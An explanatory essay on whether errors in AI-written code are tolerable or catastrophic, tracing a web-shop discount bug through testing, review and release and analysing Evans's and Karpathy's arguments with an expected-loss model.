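# Are AI errors in programming tolerable or catastrophic?

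## How the dispute arose and how code reaches its users

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write much of the new code at some large firms, and people who follow the technology closely disagree about how serious the mistakes in that code are. In January 2025 the technology analyst Benedict Evans counted software development among the first good uses of generative AI in *Are better models better?*, because mistakes there are generally easy to see or test for. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that code for real products resembles self-driving, where failures are too harmful to accept (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

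How easy it is to catch a mistake depends on which people and tools check the code before it reaches customers. Following one small change from idea to release illustrates this.

### One change, from request to revert

Suppose the marketing manager of a web shop asks for ten percent off orders of €100 or more. The request leaves open whether shipping counts toward the €100, whether a customer can also use a coupon, and what happens when a customer returns part of an order. Someone who knows the shop can stop an error just by asking about these points before any code exists.

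The specification is the written answer to such questions. Suppose it covers shipping and coupons, but nobody thought of returns. That gap will be hard to find because people at later stages mostly check the code against the specification.

Then someone writes the code. The heart of it might be a single line:

`if total > 100: total = total * 0.9`

This line contains an *error*, which here means a mistake in code, whether or not it has done any harm yet. The shop promised the discount at exactly €100 too, but `>` means "more than", so the line needs `>=`. Tools on the programmer's own machine can catch some errors at this stage, such as a misspelt name or an attempt to multiply a date by a price. They don't catch this one, because `>` is a valid comparison.

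The programmer now submits a *change*, a set of edits that go into the shared codebase together. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, a change is usually submitted as a *pull request*. Submitting it starts a series of automatic checks called continuous integration. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* lists the typical ones: automated tests, a check that existing features still work, a scan for security holes, and a check that the change fits with the rest of the project.

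An automated test is a small program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Orders of €150 and €99 should come to €135 and €99, and the code passes both tests. An order of exactly €100 should come to €90, but the code gets this wrong, so the test fails and blocks the change. This test can catch the error only if somebody thought to write it and knew the expected result. Engineers call whatever supplies that result the *test oracle*.

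The specification serves as the oracle for the €100 order, but there is no oracle for returns. Suppose a customer orders goods for €120, pays €108 after the discount and sends back an item with a list price of €40. If the shop refunds €40, the customer keeps €80 worth of goods for €68. A proportional refund would be €36. A strict shop would refund only €28, because the remaining €80 no longer qualifies for a discount. Tests can't show which refund is correct until a person decides which one the shop wants.

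Next, a second programmer reviews the change before it goes in. A reviewer can ask about a case that the tests don't cover, such as returns. Software now does some of this review too. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated reviewer built on Claude, the company's own model, checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase for bugs and security flaws before they can merge.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from an engineering analytics platform to study 718 firms and found that review became the bottleneck for the extra code once firms adopted AI agents. The time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49% on average, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, and by March 2026 agents were writing 23.3% of all review comments.

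After approval, the programmer merges the change into the codebase that everyone else builds on. The change reaches customers only when the firm releases it to *production*, the live system they use, which is separate from the copies programmers use for testing. Some firms release merged code automatically within minutes, while others collect changes for weeks first.

A careful shop introduces new code gradually, in a *staged release*. It might send one percent of visitors through the new checkout, wait a day, raise the share to ten percent, and only then include everyone. This limits how many people an error can affect, and if something visibly breaks in the small group, the shop can stop the release before the error reaches everyone else. But an error that affects only orders of exactly €100 could go unnoticed, because one percent of visitors may not place such an order in one day.

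Monitoring continues during and after the release. Programs count crashes, slow pages and completed orders, and alert an engineer when a number moves too far. If the discount code crashed the checkout, somebody would know quickly. If it wrongly charges a customer €100 for a €100 basket, the page still loads and the payment clears. This is still a *failure*, meaning wrong behaviour of a running system that someone outside it can notice. The customer may complain, which is often how a shop learns of such failures.

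Until the first €100 order, the `>` is a *latent error*, one that stays unnoticed in running code until some condition triggers it. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach retells a real case that Karpathy described from his own work. Karpathy had a coding agent build MenuGen, an app that turns a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. The agent linked each user's payment account to their Google account by comparing email addresses, when it should have given every user a permanent ID. This worked until a user's two addresses differed.

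Once someone has traced a failure to a change, the usual remedy is a *revert*, which removes the change after it has been merged. This can take minutes, and the next customer gets the old behaviour. A revert doesn't recover refunds that the shop has already paid out, or help the customers who paid €100 and never wrote in. Somebody has to find and correct those orders by hand.

### Three ways of using AI

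AI can take over the writing step in quite different ways, and the difference that matters most here is who reads the code.

With line-by-line suggestions, the tool proposes the next line or the rest of a function, and the programmer accepts it or keeps typing. In the shop example, `total > 100` would appear on the screen and the programmer would press a key to accept it. The programmer has seen every line, if only for a second, and the rest of the code's path to users is unchanged.

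An agent works from an instruction such as "add the discount rule". It edits as many files as it needs, runs the tests and submits the change for review. Anthropic launched its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, the month after Evans made his remark. Code written by a person has been read by its author before it reaches the reviewer, but the reviewer may be the first person to read an agent's code, unless the person who gave the instruction also reads it.

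In *vibe coding*, a term that Karpathy coined, nobody reads the code. A person describes what they want, tries the result and asks for corrections until it seems to work. Karpathy exempted much vibe coding from his comparison with self-driving. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* that people can "go wild" if bugs can hurt only themselves, but should take a step back once others use the program. In Gulf News' *90% of developers surveyed now use AI coding agents at work*, Nadia Rinsky of JetBrains, which sells programming tools, said that a team with an early prototype can hand more over to an agent, while a critical service may need a person to review every change closely.

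Professionals don't always respect that line. Willison describes the company StrongDM, which in 2025 began to work under the rule that nobody reads the code. He distinguishes this from the milder rule that nobody types the code. He thought the milder rule was crazy six months earlier but now finds it practical, and he estimates that he did not type about 95% of the code he produces.

As models improve, people are also tempted to read less of the code. Willison dates a jump in reliability to November 2025, when GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and Karpathy noticed one in December. Dubach quotes Karpathy as saying that he could then no longer remember when he had last corrected the system, and that he trusted it more and more. "And then I was vibe coding," Karpathy said. Both remarks that open the dispute predate this jump. That doesn't refute either of them, but Evans was writing about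 tools whose output a person would normally look at.

### How much code AI writes

The firms' own figures are about authorship. They give no count of how much code a person read with care.

Google reported that AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put the share at 75% in *Cloud Next ‘26*, describing the code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". He gave no method, so it is unclear how Google counts a line that an AI suggested and an engineer then rewrote. If engineers read the code before approving it, it is not vibe coding.

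Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, so it depends on *provenance*, a record of which parts of the code an AI wrote and which a person wrote. Anthropic considers 80% conservative because that record has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other software generated automatically. Its leaders had publicly said 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code.

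Documents for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing put Claude's share of contributions to the company's codebase at more than 90% in September 2026, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code reaches production without human edits, and concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The rise from 80% to 90% may therefore partly reflect a change in what was measured.

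According to the same filing, the daily volume of code per engineer in July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic had reported a multiple of 8 for the second quarter, and warned that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the number almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. That warning applies even more to the multiple of 45. The volume still matters for the path above, because no engineer reads 45 times as fast as in 2024, and Anthropic had already described human review as a bottleneck when the multiple was 8.

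Google and Anthropic both sell coding tools, so a high share is good advertising for them. Figures that cover other firms' code are lower. GitHub published its annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), on 28 October. Agents started more than 40% of all pull requests in September 2026, some 110 million of them, up from 17% in March, according to the summary in ITmedia's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. About 87% of the agent-started pull requests touched several files, compared with 79% of those where GitHub detected no agent, so reviewers more often have to follow an agent's change across files. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also sells an agent, and its count includes any pull request that began as an agent's draft, however much a person reworked it afterwards.

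Chen and Stratton do not sell a coding tool. UA.News reports that in their data, agents accounted for 10.8% of merge requests (another name for pull requests) as of March 2026, although 95% of the firms had introduced agents by then. GitHub's figure for the same month was 17%. The gap may exist because GitHub also hosts hobby projects and brand-new ones, but that is a guess. Neither figure counts line-by-line suggestions, which become part of changes that a person submits.

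Surveys do capture them, but they rely on people's impressions. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, asked 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which reports the survey, notes that the share across the whole industry remains unmeasured. In the JetBrains survey of May to July 2026, nine in ten professional developers said that they used coding agents at work at least once a week. Because that figure measures only how often developers use agents, the share of code involved could be almost any size.

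Pichai has since dropped the percentage as no longer meaningful, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. He now cites the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its internal coding agent, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and rollbacks (Google's word for reverts) fell by a third. These figures are more relevant to the dispute than any percentage of AI-written lines. But Google rolls back a change only after someone has noticed a problem and traced it to that change, and four weeks is a short time for a latent error to appear.

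## What makes an error tolerable or catastrophic

A count of reverts leaves out what the errors cost. A shop may revert one change because a button had the wrong colour, and another because it exposed the customer list. One way to put both on the same scale is to work out the expected loss per change, meaning what a change costs on average through errors that get past the checks:

expected loss per change = *p* × (1 − *d*) × *S*

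Here *p* is the chance that the change contains an error, and *d* is the share of errors that tests, reviewers and other checks catch before release. The rest, 1 − *d*, are *escaped errors*, which reach production. *S* is *severity*, the average loss an escaped error causes, including losses to people outside the firm.

An error is *tolerable* if the saving from using AI exceeds this expected loss plus the cost of checking. This judgement has to be made in advance, for a kind of work, because nobody knows when code is merged which errors have escaped. The judgement can differ for two identical mistakes. MenuGen's matching by email address could make a user lose a payment. If a hospital matched patients to their allergy records in the same way, *p* and *d* might be the same, but *S* would be far higher.

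### A year of 10,000 changes

Averages can mislead when a few errors cost far more than the rest. Suppose a firm merges 10,000 AI-written changes a year and 5% of them contain an error. Checks catch 95% of those 500 errors, so 25 escape. If each escaped error costs $2,000 in refunds and engineers' time, the firm loses $50,000 a year, or $5 per change. If AI saves the firm $50 per change after paying for the checks, the firm seems to come out $450,000 ahead.

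Now suppose that one escaped error in 1,000 costs $50 million. With 25 escaped errors a year, the firm should expect one such error every 40 years. That averages $1.25 million a year, 25 times the ordinary loss. The firm's true expected result is then a loss of about $800,000 a year.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. This firm has a 78% chance of getting through ten years without the $50 million event. If it does, its managers could look back on 250 escaped errors, all of them cheap, and conclude that errors in code are tolerable, even though 96% of the expected loss came from an event they had never seen.

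They might also be right. If only one escaped error in 100,000 costs $50 million, the rare event adds $12,500 a year and the ordinary errors matter more. Ten years of the firm's records would most likely look the same at either rate. So two people can agree about every error anyone has observed and still disagree about whether AI-written code is worth the risk, because they disagree about whether the rate of $50 million errors is one in 1,000.

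A single figure for *d* can also mislead. The checks may catch 95% of errors overall but only half of the severe ones, perhaps because severe errors tend to arise in situations that nobody thought to test. The $50 million event would then come every four years instead of every 40. Conversely, a firm that puts its best reviewers on the payment code and barely checks changes to button colours may have a low average *d* but a small expected loss. It is safer to calculate *p*(1 − *d*)*S* separately for each kind of error and add up the results.

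The volume of changes matters just as much. In the original example, each change has a 1 in 400,000 chance of leading to the $50 million loss. Suppose a better AI halves the error rate to 2.5% and the firm merges three times as many changes. Each change is safer, but the firm's yearly risk is higher because it now has 37.5 escaped errors a year instead of 25. It should expect the big loss once every 27 years. Across 1,000 firms like the original one, there would be 25 such losses a year, even though nearly all of the firms would have none that year.

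Google reported 30% more changes and a third fewer rollbacks, which could mean that either the number of rollbacks or the rate per change fell by a third. In the first case, the rate fell by almost half, and in the second, the number fell by only 13%.

### Losses that people refuse at any average

A $50 million loss once every 40 years on average has the same expected loss as $1.25 million every year. A firm with $20 million can't treat them as equal, because the big loss would put it out of business and it wouldn't benefit from any later years without losses. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) calls unrecoverable losses of this kind *ruin*. Its standard example is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and can't return to the game. Ruin becomes almost certain if people take even a small risk of it often enough. The $20 million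 firm has a 37% chance of avoiding the big loss for 40 years and an 8% chance for 100.

Catastrophic errors therefore need a separate test. An error is *catastrophic* here if it can cause a loss that people refuse to accept no matter how large the average saving: the ruin of those who bear it, deaths, or the disclosure of a very large number of people's private data.

Refusing such a loss can't mean requiring a probability of zero, because no aircraft could meet that standard. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds that safety-critical industries instead set target probabilities for catastrophic failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The paper treats the worst harm a system can do as a separate dimension of reliability, alongside others such as whether the system copes with unusual conditions.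 On this approach, the second test sets a maximum probability for the event, and a project that exceeds it fails no matter how much programming time it saves.

It is hard to decide which losses deserve a ceiling. *The Precautionary Principle* makes precaution decisive only for ruin, and lets people weigh it against other considerations everywhere else. By ruin it mainly means irreversible harm on a global scale, such as the collapse of an ecosystem. Bankruptcy is ruin for a software firm, but the economy carries on, so for society even a $50 million loss could go into the ordinary calculation. The argument for a ceiling on deaths and mass disclosures is a moral one that better data on error rates won't settle: the people who would suffer them usually get no say in the decision and little of the saving.

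### Compared with what?

People who argue about AI's errors often compare AI with different alternatives. In the example, an escaped error costs $52,000 on average, including the cost of the rare event spread across all escaped errors. Compared with perfect code, the 25 escaped errors cost $1.3 million a year. That figure fairly describes the damage, but it is a poor argument against AI because the firm can't get perfect code from anyone.

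Its programmers make mistakes too. If they would have let 20 errors escape in the same 10,000 changes, AI adds five, at an expected cost of $260,000 a year. If they would have let 30 escape, AI saves an expected $260,000 a year, not counting the time it saves. For work that somebody would have done anyway, the relevant comparison is between AI's errors and human errors. This requires a human error rate from the same kind of work and errors of similar severity. An AI that makes fewer errors than people could still be worse if more of its errors cost $50 million.

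A lot of AI-written code has no human-written version to compare it with. A volunteer who gets an AI to build a shift planner for a food bank would not have hired a programmer otherwise. The alternative is a paper list, which also has mistakes. In such cases, all of the harm from the software's errors has to be weighed against all of its usefulness.

The firm that goes from 10,000 changes to 30,000 should compare the first 10,000 with what its programmers would have written, and the other 20,000 with leaving those features out. Even if the AI makes fewer errors than the programmers, the extra changes bring more errors, so the firm still has to decide whether the new features are worth them.

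### When checking is cheap enough

Willison quotes a rule of thumb from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that error-prone AI is helpful if verifying its output is faster than doing the work yourself. Narayanan's example is finding a product that meets a list of specifications, where checking one candidate against the list is much faster than searching through hundreds of products. He adds that errors don't matter in many other uses, such as asking for ideas.

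Some programming is easy to check, like the product search. If an AI lays out a web page, a person can see at a glance whether the menu is in the right place. The shop's discount rule is harder to check. Typing the line takes seconds, and most of the work is deciding what should happen at exactly €100 or when a customer returns something. Whoever checks the AI's line has to think about the same questions, so checking it may save little time over writing it.

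The rule also doesn't specify how thorough the check should be. An engineer might catch 95% of the errors in a change in ten minutes but need a week to catch 99.9%. If writing the change by hand takes a day, the AI passes Narayanan's test for a menu app, where 95% is enough, and fails it for a payroll system that needs 99.9%. In terms of the formula, he compares the saving with the effort of checking, and *p*(1 − *d*)*S* must still be subtracted from the difference.

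Instructions and repairs also take time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case study in which a strong, expensive model read a codebase, gave a limited programming task to a cheap local model, then inspected the result and used only what was suitable. The strong model had to specify the task, review the result and recover from failures, and this extra work could use up the money saved by having the cheap model write the code. The finding covers a few selected tasks at the prices of the time, and the checker was a model rather than a person, but a programmer who supervises an agent has the same three jobs.

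Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the idea into a model of the whole economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They give every task two costs. In words, the cost of automating it is

complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

and the cost of verifying the result is

expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience.

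The first cost falls as computers get faster and knowledge accumulates. The second depends on people, who have limited time and gain experience slowly.

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good or bad. The paper contrasts a compiler error, which a programmer's tools report within milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which takes years to prove good or bad. It multiplies the wage by this whole period, not just the minutes someone spends reading, because whoever approves the work remains answerable for it until the result is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee a result without waiting for it.

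In this model, automation is safe only if automating a task costs less than a person's wage and verifying it costs less than the verification budget, the most that anyone will pay to check it. Where automating is too expensive, people keep the work. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and they make up the model's "Runaway Risk Zone". In the model, firms can still automate these tasks, and competition pushes them to do so.

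Work on code can fall in more than one place on this map. Catalini and colleagues count passing a unit test, an automated test of one small piece of code, as part of execution. Verification is the work left for a person after the measurable checks. In the web shop, testing a €100 order would be part of execution, and the decision about refunds would be part of verification.

Feedback times also vary enormously within one codebase. A misspelt name fails at once, while the wrong comparison in the discount rule goes unnoticed until there is a €100 order. The firm with 10,000 changes gets feedback on its minor errors about twice a month, and on its worst ones every 40 years. By the formula, feedback that takes ten times as long requires ten times the budget or experience. Engineers who disagree about whether code is easy to check may be thinking of different errors.

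In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray applies the model to programming, where human reviewers can't keep up and often "the code ships anyway". Catalini compares the hidden risk to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save work now but create more later.

The model is theoretical, and its authors haven't estimated it from data on software errors. They take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. They also assume that more computing power keeps making automation cheaper while human experience limits verification, which makes a gap between automation and verification unsurprising.

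The feedback formula looks doubtful for some code. A reviewer who notices a wrong comparison sign does so just as quickly whether it would have caused a failure tomorrow or next year. The formula works better as a measure of how long the firm stays exposed if the reviewer misses the error.

Whether AI errors are tolerable also depends heavily on how well AI can check AI-written code. The paper allows for such checking but assumes that AI reviewers and AI programmers share blind spots, so that checking looks cheaper while the undetected problems get worse. It includes a large penalty for shared errors without measuring one. If AI reviewers turned out to make mostly different mistakes from AI programmers, the case for a widening gap would be much weaker.

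The model also doesn't separate catastrophic errors from frequent minor ones. It calculates total harm by multiplying the amount of AI work, the share that goes unverified, and how far the work departs from what people wanted. That last number combines how often the AI goes wrong with how badly. The model can therefore describe a steady flow of bad work, but it gives the same result for 25 minor errors as for one ruinous error with the same average.

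### Who pays for the error

The wrong comparison in the discount rule overcharges a customer with a €100 basket by €10. Unless somebody complains, the €10 appears in the shop's accounts as revenue. The shop has no financial reason to look for the error, though it would quickly find one that gave everyone 90% off.

The same thing can happen with much larger losses. Suppose the firm in the earlier example is worth $5 million. If it causes a $50 million loss, it goes bankrupt and pays at most $5 million. The expected cost of the rare event to the firm falls from $1.25 million a year to $125,000. After subtracting $50,000 for ordinary errors, the firm can still expect to gain $325,000 a year from using AI. The error is tolerable to the firm only because people outside it bear most of the loss, an average of $1.125 million a year.

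Catalini and colleagues reach a similar result in an extension of their model, where a firm decides how much to spend on verification by weighing the expense against the share of the damage it will have to pay for. As that share approaches zero, the firm loses its reason to check and spends the minimum on verification. Liability and insurance would raise the share. They only sketch this extension and leave the full formal treatment for a later version, but the argument is simple enough to hold without it.

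An employee can have less at stake in an AI error than the firm does. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or pass the AI's result on unchecked. The worker weighs the effort of each option against their own reward for success and penalty for failure, both of which are usually smaller than the employer's.

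The paper's illustrative settings show how a better AI can make the work worse. The worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. By the paper's formulas, for a worker who is fast but can hardly spot the AI's errors, doing the task by hand is worth 3.5 points and handing in the AI's unchecked output is worth 3.1, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the unchecked output becomes worth 3.8 points and the worker switches. The success rate of the work then drops from 75% to 70%, and its value to the employer drops from 7.2 points to 6.2, even though the worker has judged the AI correctly and made the best choice for themselves.

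By contrast, a worker who is good at finding errors hands over the task, checks the output properly and can deliver more value than before. In the basic model, a small difference in skill near the threshold can decide whether a worker checks at all. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overrate the AI are even more likely to hand over too much, and that paying workers to check makes them check more when the employer can observe it.

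Their real-world example comes from radiology. One clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and in 39.5% with an AI's help, but took about a third less time with it. They use these figures to show how to fit their model to data, and don't claim that the figures confirm it.

Programmers who supervise agents face a similar choice between spending their own time and risking someone else's loss. The model leaves out the automated tests and second reviewer that a change usually has to pass. But the second reviewer is also an employee with limited time, and may check less carefully, assuming the first person has already looked.

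## The two arguments, premise by premise

Evans mentioned code while asking whether newer models are better, and Karpathy mentioned it while explaining why self-driving cars took so long. Neither laid out a full argument about software errors, so some of the premises below come from other people, and one comes from the opposing side.

### The case that errors are tolerable

1. People can see the mistakes in code, or test for them.
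2. If a mistake gets through, people can change the code back.
3. Many different answers are acceptable.
4. People make mistakes too.

If all four premises hold, an AI that is often wrong can still save a lot of work, and its mistakes do little more harm than the ones firms already tolerate.

Premises 1 and 3 belong to Evans, who sorts tasks by what a mistake looks like. A person can see and fix what is wrong with a draft email from ChatGPT, while a picture from an image generator may be better or worse but can hardly be wrong. He thought generative AI had caught on first in software development and marketing because both fields have these two features. He reuses a comparison he used to make about earlier machine learning: if you had 100 interns, you would have to check their work and some of it would be bad, but that would still be better than doing it all yourself.

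Evans also describes where the argument no longer applies. He asked ChatGPT how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. The model kept getting it wrong, even after he gave it the right document and told it where to look. The error bothered him less than being unable to recognise it without looking up the answer himself. He wrote that he couldn't use a language model at all for tasks like this. A current model may well find the number, but his point about checking would still apply to its other errors.

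Whether code passes Evans's own test depends on who is asking for it. The web shop's programmer can run the discount rule and see whether the price is right. If the marketing manager vibe-codes a whole checkout, she can see that the page loads, but she can't tell whether strangers can read the customers' addresses. Like the number of elevator operators, the security of the code has a right answer that she can't easily check.

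A program is "easy to test" only if somebody also knows the right answer, and nobody did for the shop's refunds. So premise 1 holds for the behaviour that someone has already decided on and can recognise, which may be most of a program's behaviour or very little of it.

Premise 3 is narrower than it seems. A programmer can write the discount rule in countless acceptable ways, with different names or in a different file, but only one price is acceptable for a €100 order. The freedom is mostly in how the code looks, which customers never see. Premise 3 would even undermine premise 1 if both were about behaviour, because a test only works if some answers count as wrong.

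Karpathy offers the clearest named support for premise 2. In his interview with Patel, he granted that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world, and completely changeable. But he was explaining why software firms should adapt faster than carmakers did. His remark supports the claim that a firm can replace bad code quickly, but not that it can undo what the code did in the meantime, such as leaking a customer list.

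For premise 4, *Architectures of Error* (Chacón Sartori, 2025), a philosophical comparison of human and AI programming, grants that neither people nor models write error-free code. Programmers misunderstand requests, get tired and cut corners under deadline pressure. That doesn't show that AI's mistakes are as rare or as harmless as programmers' mistakes.

### The case that errors are catastrophic

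Karpathy supplied the first three of these premises and Patel the fourth.

1. A mistake in production code can become a security vulnerability that exposes the personal data of millions of people.
2. Production code therefore needs very high reliability, and each further "nine" of reliability takes as much work as the last.
3. Software has more surface area than driving, so there is more to get right.
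4. An agent writes so much code that a mistake which is rare per line can be frequent by the calendar.

Karpathy took this as one reason to expect a long wait, about a decade, before agents could do the work of an employee.

On the first premise, Karpathy said that in production code "any kind of mistake leads to a security vulnerability or something like that". He imagined hundreds of millions of leaked Social Security numbers and called the possible harm "almost unbounded", whereas a car accident injures or kills the people nearby. Taken literally, the remark about any mistake is false. The shop's wrong comparison overcharges a customer by €10 and exposes no one's data. His own MenuGen bug could make users lose credits they had bought. Many bugs do less harm, such as misaligning a button slightly.

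The argument still works with the weaker claim that a few mistakes become serious vulnerabilities and nobody can tell in advance which ones. But then it needs an estimate of what share of mistakes do, which Karpathy doesn't give. For the firm with 10,000 changes a year, whether AI was worth using depended on how rare its $50 million errors were.

#### The march of nines

A demo that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability. At 99% it has two, and at 99.9% it has three. Each nine cuts the remaining failures to a tenth, and Karpathy holds that each takes the same amount of work. If *f* is the failure rate and *k* is the work per nine, then

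total work = *k* × log₁₀(1/*f*)

Going from 99.99% to 99.999% therefore takes as much work as getting to 90%, although someone watching a demo would hardly notice the difference. That is why Karpathy distrusts demos. In about 2014 he took a ride in a Waymo self-driving car that he remembers as perfect, and he thought the technology was close to ready. He guesses that the team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly two years for each.

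He wasn't sure of that count, and it comes from one product. The rule is also less discouraging than he makes it sound. Each nine brings a tenfold improvement for the same amount of work, whereas each would take more work than the one before if the last failures were harder to remove than the first. A bigger team or better tools could do the same work in less time.

With code, the model also doesn't have to provide all the reliability itself. Suppose an agent gets only 90% of its changes right, and tests and reviewers catch 99% of the errors. Then one change in 1,000 reaches production with an error, so the whole process has three nines of reliability, although the agent has only one. This works only if the checks catch 99% of the errors, including the ones that matter most. A self-driving car has no comparable check, because there is no time for anyone to review a turn of the steering wheel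 before the car makes it.

Karpathy's point about surface area supports the opposite conclusion. He said driving is one of thousands of things people do, while software engineering in general covers far more. An agent might be 99.9% reliable on web shops and 90% reliable on payroll systems, and the payroll department could learn very little from an average over both.

#### Rare per line, frequent by the calendar

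Patel adds a comparison with human drivers, who he says make a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. These figures are consistent only for someone who drives 57,000 miles a year, but the argument doesn't depend on exact numbers. A coding agent would be much harder to release if the firm had to show that the agent could go seven years without a mistake. An agent also writes seven years' worth of code in far less than seven years.

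If a catastrophic error happens once per seven programmer-years, a system with the output of 100 programmers would cause one about every 26 days. To cause only one every seven calendar years, it would have to become 100 times more reliable per line, which means two more nines. At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, that would take about four years, just to offset the extra volume of code.

The arithmetic is right, but 100 human programmers with the same error rate would also cause a catastrophe every 26 days. Volume is therefore an argument against AI only where AI increases the total amount of code written.

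The rate can't be realistic for truly catastrophic errors. At that rate, a million programmers, far fewer than the world has, would cause one every four minutes. People's actual rate must be much lower, and the checks around them may be much of the reason. So it matters whether those checks can grow with the volume of code. If reviewers have to read ten times as much code in the same hours, the error rate per line will rise.

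### Is programming really like driving?

One of Patel's objections to Karpathy in the interview was that self-driving took so long largely because engineers had to build perception and common sense from nothing. Language models, including those that also handle images, now come with much of both. If someone waves a car down the road in an unusual way, such a model should understand the gesture without special training. Using AI in a new field might then be like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

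Karpathy wasn't sure how much language models gain without extra work. He agreed that they generalise more widely than a driving system, and even that a special-purpose system may be harder to build in some ways. But he said the models were still fallible and had many gaps, each of which would take work to fill. He was judging the models of October 2025, and this is the part of his argument that later models can most directly weaken.

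Patel also pointed out that a car has to react in a split second, which limits the size of the model it can run, while office work has no such limit. Karpathy called this roughly right, but expected some limits on delay in practice because serving AI to so many users would take a huge amount of computing power. Neither man mentioned that a coding agent can use the extra time to catch errors by running tests, trying again and waiting for a reviewer, though this may be the biggest difference between code and driving.

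Finally, Patel said that copies of a model are cheap, whereas every additional self-driving taxi needs a new car. In response, Karpathy made his concession about bits and agreed that software firms should adapt much faster as a result. The concession weakens his forecast of slow adoption but not his fear of large losses, since a firm can copy a bad line of code as easily as a good one.

Karpathy also replied that self-driving isn't finished. He said Waymo still had very few cars because they weren't economical, and that people in remote centres helped the cars more than passengers might expect. "We haven't actually removed the person," he said, only moved them out of sight, though he admitted he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. He also expected law, insurance and public hostility to slow AI down, and asked what the equivalent would be of people putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars.

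The engineer who approves the AI's code plays the same role in programming as the hidden operator does in driving. A high share of AI-written code therefore doesn't prove that AI can program alone, just as an empty driver's seat doesn't prove that a car can drive itself.

### What Karpathy has said since

In the same interview, Karpathy said of vibe coding, "It's slop," as quoted in the blogger thezvi's commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He had just written nanochat, a minimal ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines, and had used agents only for routine parts. The models kept trying to replace his custom versions of standard components with the standard ones.

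Within months Karpathy was working quite differently. On 5 February 2026, a year after he coined "vibe coding", he proposed the term *agentic engineering* for professional work. The Hans India's *Karpathy Says “Vibe Coding” Is Fading* quotes his post, in which he wrote that programmers now directed and oversaw agents and "99% of the time" did not write code directly. Vibe coding had suited throwaway projects and demos. Professionals now worked through agents by default, but "with more oversight and scrutiny", according to Outlook Business' *Software Engineering Might be Obsolete Soon, ‘Agentic Engineering’ is the Future* (2026). Observer's *‘Vibe Coding’ Inventor Andrej Karpathy Has a New Term for A.I. Engineering* (2026) quotes the aim as using agents "without any compromise on the quality of the software".

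He kept to this standard in a talk that spring at an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia. In the transcript, Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he says that vibe coding lets anyone make software, while agentic engineering preserves the quality of professional work. He adds that programmers are "not allowed to introduce vulnerabilities due to vibe coding" and remain responsible for their software. When hiring, he would ask a candidate to build a large, secure web service with agents, then have ten other agents try to break into it.

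So Karpathy changed his mind about what agents can write, but not about the damage a mistake in production can do. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026) lists the engineer's remaining tasks as designing the specification, inspecting the changes, writing tests and limiting agents' permissions. An AI wrote the summary from Karpathy's talk, and he read it before posting. These tasks are close to what Evans asks of someone with 100 interns.

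Karpathy also thinks agents got good at code so quickly because AI firms train models by rewarding results that a computer can check, and code offers plenty of those, such as whether a program runs or a test passes. That supports premise 1 of the tolerable case. But if training rewards what tests can measure, the remaining mistakes should be concentrated in what tests measure poorly. Karpathy's complaints fit this. He found it baffling that an agent would match payments by email address, which is plausible code but bad design. In the talk, as Dubach quotes it, he says that agents' code can give him "a little bit of a heart attack" because it is bloated, repetitive and brittle, even though it works.

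### How reliable is reliable enough?

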